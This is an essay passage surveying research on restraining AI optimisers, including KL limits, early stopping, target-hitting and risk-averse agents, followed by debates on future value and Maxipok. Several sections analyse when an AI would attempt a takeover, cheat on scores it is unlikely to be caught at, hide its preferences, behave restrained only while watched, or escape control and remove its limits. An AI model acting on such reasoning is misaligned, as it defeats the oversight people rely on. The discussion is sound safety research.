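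Suppose a person would never delete a company's backups. A careful imitator can't be certain of that in a situation it hasn't met before, so it might put the chance at one in a thousand. An AI that always deleted the backups would then have a divergence from the imitator of log 1,000, about 6.9, which a limit of 10 would allow. Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem applies generally to an ideal imitator. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, an AI can switch to a nearly reward-maximising plan, and the added divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the triggering event, not on how safely the people behaved. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

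The team looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, while another copy played the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 on the divergence over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the one with a limit of 10 in 85 per cent of cases.

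A divergence of 10 is enough for a model to always do something that the original model would do one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations the original model was trained on had a teacher who repeatedly met friendly remarks with silence. The model was too weak to test the theorem fully, and a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe. But the experiment supports the central point that a simple habit can add most of its divergence when it starts and very little as it continues.

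Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of deleting the backups at 2 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is right, an AI that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person. Requests for help also become rare in the long run. But when they wrote, nobody knew how to compute such an imitator for a real language model.

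### Knowing when to stop

Another approach lets the AI pursue an imperfect goal but stops training before the AI does harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward, which stands for the imperfect goal, until the point reaches the edge of the set of possible policies. After that, the point can only move along the edge.

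Suppose the true reward points at most an angle θ away from the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. It can lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

Developers should therefore stop optimising once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its fastest rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest rate.

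Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19 per cent of their 30,400 experiments. With it, this never happened. But the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. On average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the world. And if the real angle is larger than the developers think, the rule may give no protection at all. It replaces the problem of writing down the right goal with that of knowing how wrong the goal is, which is easier but still hard. (Goldilocks' Law leaves a similar gap.)

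Neth discusses a less demanding strategy called chill optimisation. People build the best proxy they can, let the AI maximise it, and stop it when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is going up or down, not to measure it.

Even stopping an AI once it starts making things worse is difficult. Suppose an AI improves the world by one point a year for ten years and then makes it worse by two points a year, and people notice changes five years late. By the time they see the first decline, the whole gain has gone. They may also misread the cause, because a natural disaster could make things worse while the AI was helping, and good luck could hide the harm it was doing. Neth thinks the strategy is plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions can keep a failing policy going. With an AI, the strategy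 also requires that the system let people switch it off. Neth considers that problem more tractable than finding the best proxy for every situation. That seems right, but the problem is least likely to be solved for the AI that most needs stopping.

### Hitting a target exactly

A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature rather than making it as warm as possible. The SatisfIA research project, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, aims to design AIs that pursue their goals in a similar way. Such an AI tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, whereas a satisficer also accepts a higher total.

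In an example adapted from the project, an AI goes shopping for apples, which come in packs of three. It can walk to the market and buy one or two packs, or take a bus that has a two in three chance of arriving before closing time. A maximiser's only best plan is to walk and buy two packs. An AI that aims for four apples on average can take the bus and buy two packs if it arrives in time, or walk, buy one pack, and buy a second one time in three. Many plans meet this target, so the AI's designers can add safety rules for choosing among them, such as a preference for changing as little as possible.

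The project proves that an AI with a correct model of the world can hit, on average, any target between the lowest and highest totals it could expect. The proof doesn't restrict how the AI does this. An AI told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature matches the target. The project's own method avoids these extremes by mixing an action that would slightly overshoot with one that would slightly undershoot, but the safety still comes from the extra rules rather than from the target.

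An AI told to make a million paperclips with the greatest possible certainty can keep gaining from recounts, but an AI with an exact target gains nothing from another recount once the expected number is right. The AI with the exact target would also treat a helper that made too many paperclips as a failure. However, under the project's approach, designers would write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the AI learns, so they couldn't use a single large neural network. Putting a target in the instructions isn't enough, because small models in BioBlue still let one quantity run far past its target.

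### Giving the AI less to gain

An AI could also be a full maximiser and still leave people in charge, if it were risk-averse, like the one that kept its single star instead of gambling it on the rest. Suppose an AI values *x* thousand dollars at

1 − *e*^(−*x*).

An AI might value a guaranteed $5,000 at 0.993 and all the money in the world at 1. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 99.3 per cent.

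Like any ceiling, the curve restrains the AI only if it levels off low enough, which here means within the range of what people can offer. The AI also has to trust people to deliver what they offer. If it thinks they are only 50 per cent likely to do so, a takeover becomes worthwhile at about a 50 per cent chance of success, a lower threshold than if it trusted them, and a cautious AI might seize control as insurance.

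A 2026 proposal applies similar reasoning to any modest preferences a model already has. A hungry person may steal, and the simplest way to prevent that is to feed them. If a model prefers high scores, developers could give it high scores unless they catch it undermining them, with a small bonus for good work. These scores needn't change the version of the model that people use.

For example, suppose a model can score up to 1 on a task and would score 0.5 by working honestly. Cheating scores 1 if undetected and 0 if detected, so it has the higher expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. If developers instead guarantee 0.95 for any honest attempt and use the remaining 0.05 to reward quality, the same honest work scores 0.975, and cheating has the higher expected score only when the chance of detection is below 2.5 per cent.

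The hardest part is finding out what a model wants. When the proposal's author explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it had such preferences, it generally denied having any. A model might also hide them, or doubt that developers would keep their word. A satisfied model might stop trying hard, and training it to work harder could make it want more. If a tenth of a model's motivation were a real ambition for power, satisfying the other nine tenths could even make it more dangerous, because the ambition would then drive its behaviour. The proposal is probably most useful for models that can't yet take over, when they do safety research that people find hard to check and a model chasing its score would be tempted to cut corners.

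### Would the restraint last?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anything like this would hold in a superintelligence. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it. As an agent gets cleverer, it can change more of the world with the same effort, and a lazy person who saw an easy way to create a tireless servant might well do so. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page in the supplement, puts this as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

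Their other argument is about training. They expect that developers could train a model to talk and act like a lazy person, and perhaps even to be one to some extent. A huge international effort could go further by using practice problems that penalise the model for doing too much. They predict that this would still produce only "a surface patch", which would fail once developers had pushed the AI hard enough for it to cure cancer. They think pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it a little and never building anything that pushes harder.

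The argument about the servant is essentially Armstrong's, and it is very strong against satisficers but weaker against the other designs. An AI with an exact target has a reason not to build a servant that would overshoot, a risk-averse AI might avoid building one for fear of losing control of it, and a quantilizer would rarely build one if people rarely would. The argument about training applies to every design that depends on what the AI has learned to want, including risk aversion and preferences that take few resources to satisfy. It doesn't apply directly to early stopping, KL limits or a hand-written decision rule, which don't require the AI to want restraint. But if the AI could rewrite itself or escape the developers' control, it might be able to remove those limits too.

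Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to reject lazy AIs because tenacious ones make more money. The rewards lost to early stopping give this some support. But KL limits were already standard for leading language models in 2024, so companies will accept some restraint when it makes the product work better.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about simple and stable planning rests mostly on their reading of past research, but their prediction that trained restraint would be only a surface patch is testable. Researchers could train a model to stop when a result is good enough, then keep training it on harder and harder problems without further penalties for overdoing things. At each stage they could give it unfamiliar tasks and an easy chance to hand the work to a more persistent agent. If the restraint faded as the model improved, or if the model started delegating, the result would support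 Yudkowsky and Soares. If the restraint held across several large gains in ability, their case would be weaker. Wang and colleagues' finding that more capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious job is slight evidence against them, though a dislike of tedious work could also lead a model to delegate. Lasting restraint would be harder to interpret than fading restraint, because a capable model might decline to delegate only while it thought people were watching.

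## Are there futures between a near-best one and a catastrophe?

Designers restrain a maximiser because they fear it has the wrong goal. If it had the right one, stopping short of the maximum would only waste value. But people disagree about which goal is right, so one person could judge a future near-best while another judges it a near-total loss.

### The most pleasure per gram

Suppose an AI turns all the matter it can reach into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per gram. Whether this is good depends on what makes a life go well, on which philosophers have three main theories. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Objective list theories add other goods, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants.

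To a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible, converting everything into blissful matter is the best possible outcome. On an objective list theory, it loses almost everything of value, because the blissful matter has no friends and learns nothing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also considers the reverse case. If hedonism is true, a universe of people who learn, love and make art is a tremendous waste, since the same resources could have supported "happiness machines". A maximiser of pleasure would presumably take living people apart too, because human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

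The three theories seldom conflict today, since money, education and medicine tend to make people happier, wiser and better able to get what they want. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the familiar part of a city, then split and end on opposite sides of it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient pleasure-producing systems and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a radical loss.

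### Paperclippers to one another

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the fear of slightly wrong values should apply only to AIs. His definition of value fragility covers any two agents, and the usual reasons for believing in it seem to apply to people too. Strong optimisation is supposed to make goals that agree in ordinary cases lead to different outcomes, and nobody has said how small a difference in values is safe. Soares expects the first AIs to have tangled minds whose final goals depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts, but human minds are tangled too. Yudkowsky argues that a wrong belief gets corrected when its predictions fail, while nothing similar corrects a wrong utility function. The same would be true of a person thinking about ethics.

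Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that correspond to nothing real. These are two of the futures Yudkowsky uses to show how value can be lost. If the friends still felt this way after careful reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Hedonists might also be paperclippers to one another, if some wanted "hedonium-1" and others "hedonium-2". To want the same thing, they would have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and on which experience is best, possibly including experiences nobody has ever had.

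Taken to its limit, this reasoning would stop people from trusting even their own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, an AI whose values differed from ours only as much as people's values differ from one another needn't be a disaster. That doesn't show that training would get an AI that close.

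Perhaps people would agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a random walk in which two people start from the same place and wander independently. The expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average. The model assumes that nothing draws them towards the same answer, which is the point in dispute. Objective moral truths might draw them together, but a person could learn such a truth and not care, or avoid learning it.

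### Excellent or nearly worthless?

If every imperfect goal led to a worthless future, possible futures would fall into two groups, near-best and worthless. Bostrom once suggested something similar in support of a rule he calls Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do the most impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

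In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the underlying assumption Dichotomy. It holds if the future will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero value and the other at some high value, and nothing people do can bring about a future outside them. Improving the future within a cluster then matters very little compared with moving from the low cluster to the high one.

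Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and count a catastrophe as zero. An action that changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes the expected value of the future by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) · *K*₀ + *P*₁ · (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

Maxipok depends only on the first term. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and freedom. If *K*₀ is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, although it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. If Dichotomy were true, this case couldn't arise, because no future would be merely 5 per cent worse.

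Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time, so a society that achieved 1 per cent of what was possible would go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps never to find out. A related argument is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on doing good, much as the AI with many modest wants used its spare stars for titanium cubes. But someone might endlessly want to collect galaxies, or to build temples to the wrong god. And Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that present-day billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

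Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low ceiling, because most futures without a catastrophe would then come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people at peace. Few of us would swap it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But suffering seems to have no matching floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures worse than extinction could then vary enormously in how bad they are. With about 10²² reachable stars, even a tiny chance of a hell that used them all would give humanity's survival a negative expected value.

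The last argument is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use, so any future that didn't aim at exactly this use would be nearly worthless by comparison. The worthlessness of almost every possible arrangement of matter isn't enough to show this. People make cars even though almost every possible arrangement of metal fails to be one. There is some evidence that experiences vary enormously, but it falls far short of showing a thousandfold difference. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

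MacAskill and Assadi offer a test that points the other way. They ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years. If value is intensity multiplied by time, preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

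They have two more general objections to Dichotomy. Groups with different values might divide the universe, and if those who pursued the best use of resources held 30 per cent of it, the future could be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. Uncertainty about how value is distributed across possible futures also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks two clusters and an even spread are equally likely should expect a mixture of the two, which isn't dichotomous. This argument would fail if the best futures were vastly better on the two-cluster view, since that view would then dominate the average. But the same reasoning would give still more influence to views with even higher stakes, without end.

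The point about division is the more convincing of the two, but it is weakest in the paperclip story, because a single linear maximiser that controls everything has nobody to divide the universe with.

Abandoning Maxipok changes priorities only if something short of catastrophe can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think it can. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of themselves, and whoever first settles a star system may be able to hold it forever. They consider a permanent settlement of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction. They conclude that people should also work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Examples are the rights of digital minds and the division of space. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary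 of the paper, replied that Maxipok could still be a valuable rule of thumb even if the strict version is false. That seems right when safety and quality don't conflict.

### Losing most of the value without a catastrophe

Even with a continuous range of possible futures, a good one may be hard to reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one. They define the best feasible future as the luckiest outcome in ten thousand. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is half as good as the best if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best and extinction.

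By this measure, the common-sense utopia can be almost perfect or almost worthless, depending on how value grows with resources. If value is linear in resources, a utopia occupying a single star system achieves at most about one part in 10²² of what was possible. A gamble with a one in 10²¹ chance of the best future, and extinction otherwise, would be better. If value instead has a low upper limit, the same utopia could achieve more than half of that limit.

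Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if very few futures count as mostly great, and easygoing if many do. They compare several shapes of value function.

| Shape of the value function | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Most resources in almost exactly the best use |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | The same, because humanity's part is so small |
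| Low ceiling on what humanity adds, with goods and bads valued separately | Almost no bads anywhere |
| Low ceiling on what humanity adds, with bads first subtracted from goods | A modest surplus of goods |

To see the difference between the last two, let *x* good star systems be worth 1 − 2^(−*x*), so that one is worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1. Let *x* bad ones be worth the negative of that. Suppose we fill 10²² star systems and all but one are good. If we value goods and bads separately, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with ten bad systems it falls to about 0.001. If we instead subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula, the surplus is still enormous in both cases, so the total stays at almost exactly 1.

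Only the last view is easygoing, and it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, the future would have a value of zero, no better than extinction. One more good star system would raise its value to 0.5, making it a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. They make a good case that such views are hard to construct, but the linear view that remains has an equally strange consequence, because someone who held it would gamble a wonderful world on a minuscule chance of a better one. They also consider only views that can compare every pair of futures and give each future a number, and they acknowledge that most people probably don't hold such a view.

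The choice is even harder when one is unsure which view is right. Suppose the safe option almost guarantees a common-sense utopia, while the bold one gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that either option can be better, depending on how one converts value on one theory into value on another.

Most of the losses they describe would be hard for the people living in those societies to notice. A peaceful, wealthy society might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and let them outnumber everyone else. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or let whoever reaches a galaxy first keep it. Past reforms often happened because the victims protested, but designers could make digital servants that enjoy their servitude and never complain, and people who don't exist can't object to being left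 out.

MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and surviving futures average 10 per cent of the best feasible value, removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future perfect would add 72. Nobody can do either completely, though, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against trying to improve surviving futures is doubt about how much anyone can improve them.

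In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or neutral. Today's world, with all its harm and pain removed, might have no more value than that. On a linear view, a future could therefore meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and still be a delightful place to live.

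### Ten dimensions at 90 per cent

How much a single flaw lowers a future's value depends on whether the values of its different dimensions add together or multiply. Suppose a future scores 90 per cent on each of ten dimensions, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. It is worth 90 per cent of the ideal if its value is the average of those scores, but only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) if its value is their product. With nine perfect scores and one zero, the average is still 90 per cent, but the product is zero.

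*No Easy Eutopia* suggests that value may often behave like a product of several dimensions. A life with loving friends, a good job and severe chronic pain may be much closer in value to an average life than to the best one. In the paper's toy model, each dimension gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. The table compares the product of five dimensions with their average, and treats a one-in-a-thousand outcome as the best future.

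| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best future | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Expected score | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Expected score as a share of the best | 7% | 58% |
| Chance of at least half the best score | 1.5% | about 70% |

So the same random scores make a mostly great future rare in one case and normal in the other, with no catastrophe in either.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, although futures full of suffering are easy to imagine. The number of dimensions is also somewhat arbitrary. Counting physical and mental health as two dimensions instead of one halves the expected product, even though the future is the same. And the scores probably aren't independent, because a wise society would tend to do well on many dimensions at once. If all five scores always moved together, the expected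 product would be 17 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

Some dimensions of value, such as consciousness, probably multiply the value of the others, but not all do, so a future's average score across dimensions is a poor guide to its value unless we know which dimensions the others depend on.

### Sharing the universe

Much of the worry about slightly wrong values assumes that one agent controls everything. Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly about power, since people have never shared a single utility function and have lived together partly because none of them could become dictator of the universe. But he doubts that having many powerful agents is enough. If one AI maximises paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the result may be more varied but hardly better, and people could be too weak to bargain for a place in it. Agents with good values need enough power to protect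 what they value, but they don't need to control everything.

A reader of the essay objected that not every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. Otherwise, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The objection is fair for newcomers who trade and obey the same laws, but it offers little reassurance about newcomers strong enough to ignore those laws.

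The case for sharing is clearest when one side is easily satisfied. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose giving the Milky Way to the majority and every other reachable galaxy to the minority, so both would get almost everything they want.

Two linear views are harder to satisfy together, but they may still gain from trade. Suppose two groups each hold half of all resources, and each considers the other's favourite use worthless. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50 per cent of its ideal. If they can find a hybrid that scores 80 per cent on both views, perhaps beings that are both blissful and wise, they can devote everything to it and each get 80 per cent. But if each view's ideal is very specific, the best hybrid might score only 1 per cent on both, and they would do better to keep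 to their own halves. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to gain from trading with each other than with an environmentalist.

Competition could also destroy what the groups had divided. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith considered "locust-like" agents that only want to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent with good values can copy a paperclip maximiser's whole strategy until the time comes to make paperclips, but it can't copy a locust that burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, because it wants to use the galaxy. It also can't negotiate an end to the waste, because the locust wants the waste. Preventing anyone from creating locusts might require a frightening amount of central control. Carlsmith grants that a locust world might have some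 value, because building spaceships takes intelligence and perhaps consciousness. One commenter thought it about 80 per cent likely that space favours defenders, and estimated the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked at around 20 per cent.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If one group cares about suffering and another doesn't, the second can threaten to create suffering unless the first hands over its galaxies. Suppose groups spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats. The future loses about 2 per cent of its value if bads count as much as goods, but it is worse than nothing if they count a hundred times as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with such different values could agree on a stable legal system to prevent such threats.
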